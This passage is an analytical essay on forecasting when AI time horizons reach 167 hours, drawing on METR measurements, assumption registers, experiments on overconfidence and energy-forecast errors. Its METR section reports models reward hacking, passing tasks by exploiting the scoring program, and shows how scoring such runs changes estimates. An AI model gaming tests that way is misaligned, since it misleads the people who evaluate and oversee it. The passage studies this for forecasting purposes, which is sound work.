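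METR also needs enough long tasks to measure the time horizons of the best models. METR's February progress report (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. He concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. The November update adds much longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates. Cotra had warned in March that people often guessed the times for long tasks instead of measuring them.

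Errors in human times affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months at 122 days per doubling. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, which would bring the date forward by six to ten weeks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, METR would underestimate the length of hard tasks more than that of easy ones, which would also change the doubling time.

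Cheating causes the largest disagreement. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and change scores where necessary. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's June evaluation gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. If the horizon doubles every 122 days from June, it reaches 167 hours in about October 2027 when starting from 11.3 hours, and in November 2026 when starting from 71 hours. At more than 270 hours, the claim was already true in June. A forecaster should therefore fix the scoring rule in advance, because the same model behavior can pass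 or fail the test depending on the rule.

Continued growth also requires developers to keep investing in better models and releasing them. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found the company's test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research, with great uncertainty. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months but had no confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding changed several times during the study.

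Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. A deliberate slowdown may threaten the date more than a bottleneck. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The claim counts only released models, so holding back a finished model would delay the date just as stopping a training run would. METR's study covered three recent Anthropic models that the company had not released, so a private model could reach 167 hours well before a public one.

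The step from test tasks to real work has the weakest support. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers.

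OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on the shorter ones, so the length of task that agents completed at a given rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. But 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks implies that the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was only a few hours, while METR's tests put it at about 40 hours for the best public models. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

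Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's method at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at 122 days each. If that gap stayed constant and also applied at 50% success, month-long research work would arrive in early 2029 instead of May 2027. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

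### The completed register

The register has only some of the columns used in government, engineering and finance. Support is rated strong, moderate or weak, and effects are measured from the central date of mid-May 2027.

| Assumption | Basis | Support | Effect on the date if wrong | Signpost | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent growth is a better guide than growth since 2019 | Recent fits; Astra at about 40 hours | Moderate | Early March to mid-October 2027 | Best public horizon below 70 hours at the end of January 2027 | Fithian: some tasks were unusually easy for their length |
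| 2. Growth stays exponential up to 167 hours | Best of the curves METR compared; no break by November | Moderate over two doublings | Five weeks earlier if doublings shorten by 10%; never if growth levels off first | No public model beats Astra by 3 March 2027 | Ge and colleagues: growth will level off |
| 3. METR has enough long tasks to place the best models | Longer tasks added in November | Weak to moderate | Four months either way for a factor of two | METR again calls its highest values unreliable | Lee: apparent acceleration may be an artifact |
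| 4. Human times are accurate | Timed attempts, with estimates for many long tasks | Strong for the doubling time, weak for the level | Five months either way for a factor of 2.3 | Timed attempts at week-long tasks differ from the estimates by a factor of two | Transformer: small, biased sample of people |
| 5. METR's treatment of cheating is sound | Automatic flags and human review | Weak | From already true to about October 2027, using GPT-5.6 Sol | Two treatments put one model on opposite sides of 167 hours | METR's own range for GPT-5.6 Sol |
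| 6. Inputs keep growing and developers keep releasing models | AI is speeding up research; METR saw no serious bottleneck | Moderate for the next six months | Delay roughly equal to any pause | A leading developer stops training or holds back a finished model for three months | Mother Jones: key evidence is secret |
| 7. Success on tests carries over to real work | Success is rising on OpenAI's research tasks | Weak | None for this claim; about 20 months for real work | OpenAI's success on four-to-eight-hour tasks is still below 50% in April 2027 | Naam: the gap is growing |

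The 70-hour signpost comes from the competing trend lines. By the end of January 2027, a doubling time of 122 days predicts about 94 hours, while 196.5 days predicts about 68. A single model could fall short of 70 hours because of bad luck or a late release, so the signpost should prompt a review of the first row, not an automatic switch to the slower trend. A published register would also list an owner and a review date for each row.

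For this claim, the assumption about how to treat cheating has weaker support than the assumption that growth is exponential, which public arguments about METR's chart tend to focus on. Changing how cheating is treated can move the date by more than a year, even if growth is perfectly exponential. How much an assumption matters also depends on the deadline. If the deadline were the end of 2027, the start year would no longer be a key assumption, because even the slowest trend in the table gets from 40 to 167 hours by October.

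### Turning doubts into a probability

Dates alone don't show how likely the claim is. The rule for combining a judgment with a single premise also works for a whole register, if A now stands for all the premises holding. A excludes the seventh row, because METR can measure a 167-hour horizon whether or not it means much for office work. Combining the rows on long tasks, human times and cheating into one premise, that the measurements are sound, shortens the arithmetic and leaves four premises. The other three cover the recent growth rate, the absence of a plateau and continued inputs. If a forecaster gives each premise an 85% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.85⁴, or about 52%.

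She might think the claim 80% likely if all four premises hold. The remaining doubt is about practical matters, such as whether a developer releases a model in the six weeks between the central date and the deadline. METR also doesn't test every model, and its page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If at least one premise fails, she gives the claim 20%. Her overall probability is therefore 0.8 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.48, or 51%, even though each premise seems fairly safe on its own.

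### The multiple stage fallacy

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against this kind of calculation, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". A forecaster divides an outcome into stages, gives each a reasonable-sounding probability and multiplies them until the outcome looks very unlikely. One of his examples is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance was about 2%, and he won. One surprising result doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but a candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster first thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than it was at the start.

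The register's 51% has the same weakness, because its premises are not independent. If four premises each have an 85% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold can be anywhere from 40%, if their failures never overlap, to 85%, if they always fail together. The probability of the claim then ranges from 44% to 71%, even though the forecaster's probability for each premise stays the same.

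The number of premises also affects the result. Suppose she splits each premise into two and gives all eight parts 85%, because that is roughly what she gives to things she mostly believes. The chance that all eight hold falls to 27%, and the probability of the claim falls to 36%. To stay consistent with her original estimates, she would have had to give each half about 92%, assuming the halves are independent. A sceptic can therefore make almost any projection look improbable by adding premises, many of which will be reasonable.

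One remedy is to estimate the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones hold. With invented numbers, she might keep 85% for continued inputs, then give 92% to no plateau if inputs continue, and 92% to the recent growth rate if both of those hold. Sound measurement depends little on investment, so it stays at 85%. Multiplying the four gives 61%, which raises the probability of the claim to 57%.

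She also has to reconsider the 20% probability she gave the claim if a premise fails, because some failures would make the claim more likely. Growth could be faster than the recent trend if AI speeds up research more than expected, or a new training method could succeed where the current one had stalled. An eighth row, "other routes", should list these possibilities, with a public horizon above 130 hours by the end of January 2027 as a signpost. Suppose a quarter of the failures are of this kind and make the claim 90% likely, while the rest leave it at 20%. The average then rises from 20% to 37.5%, and the overall probability becomes about 63%.

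It also helps to write down a direct estimate of the claim's probability before building the register. If the direct estimate is 75% and the calculation from the register gives 51%, the forecaster may have overlooked a serious doubt in her direct estimate, or she may have counted one doubt twice in the register or left out another way the claim could come true. She should find out which before she averages the two numbers.

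## Experiments on whether challenging assumptions reduces overconfidence

If a forecaster lowers her probability from 75% to 51% after filling in an assumption register, she has become less confident, but that doesn't necessarily make her a better forecaster. The change improves her forecasts if the events she rates at 75% happen about half the time, but makes them worse if those events happen 85% of the time, because she was already too cautious.

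Intelligence professionals can be overconfident or underconfident. The officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident. But *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites an earlier study in which analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and making their probabilities more extreme removed much of the bias. An experiment therefore shows little if it reports only that people became less confident. It also has to measure their calibration or their accuracy, meaning how often they chose the right answer or how close their probabilities came to the correct ones.

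### What RAND found in finished intelligence

Very little direct evidence supports the key assumptions check. The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that US agencies had made little effort to learn whether such techniques improved their analysis. None of the few relevant studies it lists tested the key assumptions check, although the check is one of the most common techniques.

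Tests of other techniques gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved accuracy in one of two experiments with military analysts and had little effect in the other. Developing scenarios made predictions less accurate in two experiments, although intelligence agencies use scenarios to prepare for several futures rather than to predict one. Devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view, sometimes made people more confident in that view. This last result is worrying for the key assumptions check, because a group can believe it has answered an objection when it has only heard it.

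Artner and colleagues then read 63 intelligence products from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen of them used or mentioned a structured technique, but only one was built around a key assumptions check. Its CIA authors identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they gave the evidence on both sides, the gaps in their information, their confidence, any dissent, and what would follow if the assumption was wrong. RAND's reviewers thought this made the paper effective, but mainly for specialists, because it didn't give the single prediction a senior reader might want.

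Most of the CIA papers that used no technique predicted that the present situation or trend would continue, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind that prediction. Many AI projections do the same. The reviewers also singled out a paper from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, because it relied on a crucial assumption they considered open to challenge.

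This review provides some evidence that a key assumptions check makes an argument easier to follow, but no evidence about accuracy, because the reviewers compared the papers with standards for good analysis and not with later events. The writers chose whether to use a technique, so those who did may have had more time or been more careful anyway. The reviewers could also see which papers used one, which might have influenced their opinion of the rest of the paper.

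### A trial of a related technique

Researchers have done more to test a related technique, the *analysis of competing hypotheses*. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 to 2. The analyst counts only the negative ratings and chooses the explanation with the negative total closest to zero. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which explanation A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. The analyst would choose B, although four of the five pieces of evidence fit A better. The analyst must also test whether the conclusion would hold if a few critical assumptions or pieces of information changed, a step that closely resembles a key assumptions check.

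*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the same experiment as Mandel and colleagues, so the two papers count as one test. The experiment involved 50 UK intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn the technique in a half-day session and then use it. The other half could work however they liked.

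The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45% of the population. The analysts also knew how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, and which of them the man had. To get the right answer, an analyst had to multiply each tribe's share of the population by the chance that a member matches the man on each characteristic, then scale the four results to add up to 100%. This gives a 46% chance that the man was from the Conda, 31% from the Dengo, 15% from the Bango and 8% from the Acanda, assuming that the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

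| Measure | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested the conclusion against changed assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 64% | 100% of the 16 analysts whose working could show this |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |

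The technique made analysts far more likely to test their assumptions, but it did not measurably improve their answers. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance. However, the trial had so few analysts that it could easily have missed a real effect. Its result is compatible with the technique making analysts anywhere from 24 percentage points less likely to 29 points more likely to choose the right tribe.

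The task was also hard for this technique, which has no step for using population shares. An analyst who weighed the 12 characteristics perfectly but ignored the shares would have ranked the Acanda slightly ahead of the Conda. Only five of the 25 analysts followed their training and relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the technique's designers intended. The control group also had some help, since its members were told to consider every tribe and explain why they had rejected the others.

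The most serious limitation for the key assumptions check is that the scenario contained no false assumptions. The analysts knew that there were only four possible tribes, that the figures were correct and that a truth serum had made the man answer honestly, so testing assumptions could hardly have helped them. Dhami and colleagues argue that if the technique doesn't help with such a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That is a fair point about weighing evidence but less convincing about assumptions, because messy problems are where people make false ones.

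In a 2017 review, Coulthart called this technique effective, with a "highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject that conclusion because the earlier studies were small, often lacked a suitable control group and almost never measured accuracy. One study of 24 people, for example, found that the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no experience as analysts. The experienced analysts had shown less of this bias to begin with.

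### How a structured method can add errors

Structured techniques can also introduce errors. Dhami and colleagues say their results support warnings by Chang and colleagues (2018), among others, that such techniques can make judgments less consistent. Only one of the 25 analysts using the technique applied its rating scale consistently, while four of the nine analysts in the other group whose methods allowed a comparison were consistent.

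Extra steps require extra judgments, which people can make inconsistently across the rows of a table. An analyst might rate a characteristic that 60% of a tribe shares as "consistent" with membership in one row and "neutral" in another. A register with red, amber and green ratings carries the same risk. Inconsistency was associated with error in the experiment. Four of the five analysts with consistent ratings chose the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 with inconsistent ratings, though five people are too few to establish much.

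A technique can also replace one bias with the opposite one. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% without the technique and 177% with it. When the same people judged only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, their two probabilities added up to about 100%. Psychologists call this the *unpacking effect*, the tendency to give a possibility more total probability when judging its parts separately.

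A register prompts people to list the separate ways a projection could fail. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI projection a 30% chance of failing. She then gives a chip shortage, a lack of data, new regulation and a technical plateau a 15% chance each of being the main cause of failure, which adds up to 60%. The total may be higher because she remembered some real dangers, or only because she judged the four causes separately. If her original 30% was about right, listing her doubts has made her underconfident.

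### Repairing the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also corrected the analysts' probabilities after the experiment, without asking the analysts to reconsider them. They replaced each set of four with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30% add up to 120%, so subtracting five points from each gives 15, 25, 35 and 25%. Across both groups, this reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original.

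These improvements are less impressive than they sound. Ignoring all the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, lower than that of a typical analyst's corrected probabilities. Copying the population shares from the question would have produced an error of 9.5 points, about the same as averaging the answers of all 50 people. In the study, averaging random numbers also reduced error by a similar amount, because high and low errors cancel out. But averaging the analysts' answers made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which did not happen with random numbers, so the analysts had some useful knowledge between them.

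Both corrections are easy enough to use with AI forecasts anyway. A forecaster might give 40% to a milestone arriving in 2027, 40% to 2028 or 2029, 30% to a later date and 20% to never. These add up to 130%, so she should reduce them to total 100% before anyone relies on them. In the experiment, most of the gain from averaging came from combining two or three people's estimates, and adding a fourth made no significant difference. But neither correction can reveal a false premise. If three forecasters all assume that investment will keep growing, their average also depends on that assumption.

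### Writing down reasons for being wrong

Some older psychology experiments come closer to testing the main idea behind the key assumptions check, which is that people judge their own beliefs better when they look for reasons to doubt them. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and estimated the probability that it was right, from 50 to 100%.

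The first experiment has usable results from 68 people. Each answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first spent about three minutes per question writing down every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers and rating the strength of each reason. When they answered normally, their confidence exceeded their share of right answers by 9.1 percentage points. Writing down reasons reduced the gap to 2.8 points.

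A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, some people wrote one reason in its favour, some wrote one reason against it, and others wrote one of each. Writing a reason in favour had no effect, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. This result also suggests that extra effort alone doesn't improve calibration. Writing a reason against improved calibration, measured as the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of answers that were right. But the fall in overconfidence, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, was not statistically significant.

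People who wrote one reason of each kind showed no significant improvement. Their reasons against an answer were often just qualifications of their reasons for it. In another attempt, 44 people had to write a reason for each answer before choosing, and that didn't help either. Filling in a register row with one box for the basis of an assumption and another for dissent is much like writing one reason of each kind, so a forecaster may just write a mild caveat next to her main argument. Asking her for every serious objection before she fills in the basis would be closer to the version that worked.

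Finding objections was difficult. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people asked for a reason against their answer, because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour. In the first experiment, confidence was strongly correlated (0.66) with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against it. Looking for objections seems to have lowered people's confidence regardless of how strong the objections were. A group that completes a key assumptions check may likewise become a little more cautious about everything, even when one premise warrants much more caution.

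### Listing what is missing

A forecaster may have no evidence against her view because nobody has collected any. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues argue that people are often overconfident because they overlook missing information as well as favour evidence that supports their view. They asked some people to write down two unknown facts that would help them answer a question. Someone choosing which of four cars has the largest engine might write that she doesn't know whether one is a saloon or an SUV. They asked others for two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right, much as Koriat and colleagues had asked for reasons against an answer.

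In one experiment, they randomly assigned 254 university participants to one of these tasks or to neither. In another, 250 members of an online panel answered ten questions normally and then ten more with one of the two tasks. The table gives the results along with those of Koriat and colleagues. The first number in each cell is without the task and the second is with it. A dagger marks a statistically significant change.

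| Task | Average confidence (%) | Right answers (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koriat: all reasons for and against | 72.0 → 69.7 † | 62.9 → 66.9 | 9.1 → 2.8 † |
| Koriat: one reason against | 71.3 → 70.4 | 63.8 → 65.3 | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| Koriat: one reason each way | 71.2 → 70.3 | 64.5 → 64.6 | 6.7 → 5.7 |
| Walters, university: two unknowns | 61.1 → 56.8 † | 37.6 → 41.3 | 23.5 → 15.5 † |
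| Walters, university: two reasons for another answer | 61.1 → 61.4 | 37.6 → 44.2 † | 23.5 → 17.2 |
| Walters, panel: two unknowns | 67.8 → 62.8 † | 62.3 → 62.0 | 5.5 → 0.8 † |
| Walters, panel: two reasons for another answer | 68.0 → 66.0 † | 63.5 → 62.6 | 4.5 → 3.4 |

Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence in both experiments, but giving reasons for another answer did so less reliably. Giving reasons helped more of the university participants choose the right answer but did not change their confidence. In the panel, it lowered confidence slightly but did not improve accuracy. The difference between the two tasks may be due to chance, because neither experiment found that one reduced overconfidence significantly more than the other.

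None of the tasks that made people less confident produced a significant increase in right answers. Walters and colleagues say that right answers in the 1980 experiment rose from 62.9% to 69.7%, but 69.7% was the average confidence. Right answers rose only to 66.9%, which was not a significant increase. The best-supported benefit of these exercises is therefore that people know better how far to trust their answers. This would still help someone reading a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone to judge how seriously to take the date.

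The panel experiment also examined whether listing unknowns makes cautious people too cautious. It reduced overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on topics where people were usually overconfident, such as the calories in food, but had no significant effect where they were well calibrated or underconfident. A key assumptions check would ideally do the same, but the evidence that the effect differed between the two kinds of topic was only marginal (p = 0.063), so it would be unwise to count on that difference.

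The method works only if people can recognise what they don't know. Walters and colleagues point out that an analyst judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons might forget to ask about enriched uranium but would see its importance if prompted to think about unknowns. The prompt would not help someone who had never heard of enriched uranium. This is another reason to include people with different expertise in AI forecasts, because someone who has never bought electricity for a data centre is unlikely to list the wait for a grid connection as an unknown.

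### Practice with feedback

Training people to judge their confidence is an alternative to examining their assumptions. Koriat and colleagues compare their results with a study in which people assessed 200 answers in each of 11 sessions and got feedback on their calibration after each one. On questions of similar difficulty, overconfidence fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points, about as much as when people listed all their reasons. Nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, so a shorter course would probably have worked almost as well.

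The people who received training mostly seem to have learned to state lower probabilities. Their improvement did not carry over to tasks that used the same kind of probability scale but had different content, so someone who practises on general knowledge may remain overconfident about AI. Training on AI questions would be more relevant, but feedback arrives slowly when the questions take a year to resolve. Listing reasons needs no feedback, which is an advantage for long-range forecasts. The advantage of training is that it can also teach people that they are underconfident.

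### When more detail makes people surer

Thinking about other outcomes does not always lower confidence. Researchers have recommended asking people for a *belief distribution*, in which they divide 100% among all possible outcomes. Someone predicting a percentage might give an 8% chance to 41–50, 23% to 51–60, 48% to 61–70 and 21% to 71–80. This seems likely to make people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore. In 2010 Haran and colleagues found that 90% ranges calculated from such distributions were wider than the ranges people gave directly, and more likely to contain the right answer.

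Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the form people filled in made them seem less overconfident. People who see eight boxes may put a few percent in each because they think they are supposed to, even if they consider some outcomes impossible. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked people for a best guess, had some of them fill in a distribution, and then measured everyone's confidence the same way.

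Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered experiments, expecting that filling in a probability distribution would make people less confident in their predictions. In one experiment, people predicted how many points an American football team would score, and some then divided 100% among eight ranges, from "6 points or fewer" to "43 points or more". Everyone then estimated how likely the team was to score within five points of their prediction and chose whether to bet on it. Across the ten experiments, filling in a distribution sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident, apparently because dividing up the probabilities reinforced what they already believed. Several attempts to counteract this either failed or made people even more confident.

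These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because a person can give a wider range and also feel surer of her best guess. The wider ranges may be useful if they contain the truth more often, whatever the forecaster's reason for putting 3% in the last box. But the experiments show that a careful-looking exercise can increase confidence without adding any information. Filling in seven rows of a register, each with a value, a range and a rating, might have the same effect. Hu and Simmons did not test registers, but the possibility is a good reason to record a direct estimate before starting one.

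### The missing trial

The experiments differ from AI forecasting in several ways. Those that reduced overconfidence asked about facts with known answers. They measured confidence in a single choice, whereas AI forecasts often give a range of dates. Walters and colleagues suggest that listing unknowns might also help people whose ranges are too narrow, but leave this for future research. Each exercise took a few minutes and concerned one question, while a register contains many connected assumptions that people revise over months.

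A better test would randomly assign forecasters to work with or without a register, then score them on AI questions that have since resolved. It would also need a group that spends as much time as the register group writing about each question in any way they like, because an improvement might otherwise come from the extra time. A further group could list two unknowns for each question. Artner and colleagues heard in almost all their unclassified interviews that many analysts find structured techniques too time-consuming, especially for urgent work, so it matters whether this shorter exercise would do as well as a full register.

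One possible measure is how often a 90% range contains the result. Suppose this happens 60% of the time without a register and 70% with one. The number of independent answers that each group needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If the register raised the figure to only 65%, each group would need almost 1,500 answers.

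One person's answers are correlated, because someone who gives narrow ranges on one question probably gives them on others. This multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each forecaster answers 20 questions and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,024 answers from 52 people. At a correlation of 0.3, each group needs 119 people. Comparing more than two groups would raise these numbers.

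A 90% range can be scored by adding its width to 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, with lower scores being better. This is fairer than counting how often ranges contain the result, which would reward forecasters for making them uselessly wide. Suppose one forecaster predicts that an AI model will score 40–55% on a test and another predicts 35–65%. If the result is 51%, the forecasters score 15 and 30 respectively. If it is 58%, the first forecaster's range misses by 3 points, which raises that score to 75, while the second forecaster still scores 30.

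The choice of questions could decide the trial's outcome. Suppose the present trend has a 70% chance of continuing, and AI models will score 51% if it does and 58% if it speeds up. The wider range then has a slightly better expected score (30 against 33, where lower is better), but the narrower range will score better in most years, because the trend will usually continue. If every question depended on that trend, registers could appear harmful just because it continued that year, even in a trial with thousands of answers and the same questions for both groups.

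The researchers would need questions about many different trends, preferably over several years. They could get quicker results by giving forecasters historical data with the names and dates removed, including some trends that later broke. But the forecasters then couldn't use what they know about AI, and much of a register's value may come from experts who know why a trend might stop.

The researchers should also record what people actually do, since Dhami and colleagues found that most analysts departed from the technique they had just learned. They should still compare the full groups, including people who left half the register blank. People who complete every row are probably already more careful forecasters, so comparing only them with the control group would make the register seem more effective than it is.

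## What past forecasts show about stated assumptions

For decades, energy agencies, economists and climate scientists have published their assumptions alongside their projections, and researchers can now compare many of these projections with what happened. This evidence is less tidy than experimental evidence, but it comes from real forecasts made years ahead, with inputs that depend on one another.

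### Assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He concluded that a forecast's core assumptions mattered more to its accuracy than its method. For example, a sophisticated population model with an outdated birth rate can easily do worse than simple arithmetic with a current one. Ascher called the continued use of outdated assumptions *assumption drag*.

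Drag is hard to avoid because a lasting change in a trend looks at first like a temporary fluctuation. If a quantity's growth slows from 3% a year to 1%, and a forecaster who thinks the slowdown is temporary keeps using 3%, her figure will be 22% too high after ten years. Drag causes larger errors when growth is fast. If AI time horizons double every four months and she assumes seven, her figure will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year.

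Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and treat a fluctuation as a new trend, so always using the latest data does not solve the problem. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues distrusted the faster recent growth in time horizons for this reason. Dating each growth rate in a register shows how old it is, but someone still has to decide whether it is out of date.

Forecast errors can fall without any improvement in the assumptions. The US National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compares United Nations and World Bank forecasts of each country's population in 2000. The average error was 18% in a forecast from 1972 and 4% in one from 1994. But the first forecast looked 28 years ahead and the second only six, so the error in both was roughly two-thirds of a percent for each year ahead. Errors don't have to build up evenly, but on these figures the later forecast may have been more accurate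 only because it covered a shorter period.

### Tracing errors in energy projections

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, provides one of the longest records. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* projects American energy production, consumption and prices, and publishes the assumptions behind the figures. The main projection, the Reference case, assumes that current laws stay the same and temporary measures expire on schedule. The EIA describes its figures as what could happen given these assumptions, which makes them projections rather than forecasts.

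The EIA also reviews its old projections. Its latest review, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), explains the errors fuel by fuel and moves away from the tables of average errors in earlier editions. The figures below are from the table in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which compares outlooks since 1994 with results up to 2021.

| Measure | Average error (%) | Projections that were too high (%) |
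|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4 | 70.5 |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2 | 81.3 |
| Wind generation | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| Oil price, adjusted for inflation | 45.6 | 32.8 |
| Solar generation | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| Gas price for power stations, adjusted for inflation | 46.9 | 57.8 |
| Coal generation | 48.8 | 97.8 |
| Net petroleum imports | 487.5 | 73.5 |

The averages combine projections for the following year with others made a decade or more ahead. The figure for petroleum imports is so large partly because actual net imports fell towards zero, which makes even small errors large as a percentage. The EIA explains that total consumption was easier to project because cars, appliances and industrial equipment last for years, so demand changes slowly. Accurate projections of total consumption are therefore weak evidence that the assumptions were good.

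The last column is more useful for finding a faulty assumption. If errors were random, about half the projections would be too high. Projections of coal generation were too high almost every time, which suggests a shared cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each outlook uses the same assumptions for many years, so a single mistake can produce a long run of errors.

The EIA's projections for wind and solar power were too low partly because its Reference case assumed that tax credits would expire on schedule, and Congress extended them several times. Anyone who read the assumption and expected another extension could have predicted the direction of the error. The assumption fits the purpose of the Reference case, which is to show what current law implies, but it makes the result a poor forecast, however clearly the EIA states it. Rapidly falling equipment costs and new state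 rules also contributed to the shortfall.

Shale gas shows how one wrong input can spoil several projections. From about 2008, better drilling raised output far beyond what the EIA had assumed, so its projections of gas imports were too high. Its projections of coal use were also too high, because cheap gas replaced coal in power stations. Counting these errors as separate failures would make the model look worse than it was. Other causes also contributed to the errors, including environmental rules that sped up the closure of coal plants.

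The petroleum forecasts look more like a case of assumption drag. Outlooks from 1998 to 2018 all showed the United States as a net importer through 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019. An outlook from 1998 could hardly have anticipated the shale boom, but by 2018 the boom was a decade old.

The 2022 review names future oil prices and overall economic activity as two primary sources of error. The EIA supplies both to its model as inputs, so a wrong value for either leads to errors in other projections. Measuring how much each contributed would require rerunning the old model with the actual oil price and growth rate, or estimating statistically what it would have projected.

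In *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand*, Fischer, Herrnstadt and Morgenstern (2008) statistically analyzed 22 years of outlooks. After they allowed for errors in economic output, oil prices and the weather, the EIA still underestimated total energy demand by an average of 2% a year over the next one to five years. For particular fuels and groups of users, the consistent errors reached 7% a year. Correct values for those three inputs would therefore still have left errors that came from the model itself or from other assumptions. Fischer and colleagues suspected undetected biases in the model.

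That bias is hard to correct for because the two studies found errors in opposite directions. Fischer and colleagues found that the EIA underestimated demand, while the 2022 review found that 81% of the EIA's projections of total consumption were too high. The results aren't strictly comparable, since the review covers later years and longer horizons and doesn't adjust for wrong inputs. Still, a user who had read the 2008 paper and added a few percent to every later projection would probably have made most of them worse.

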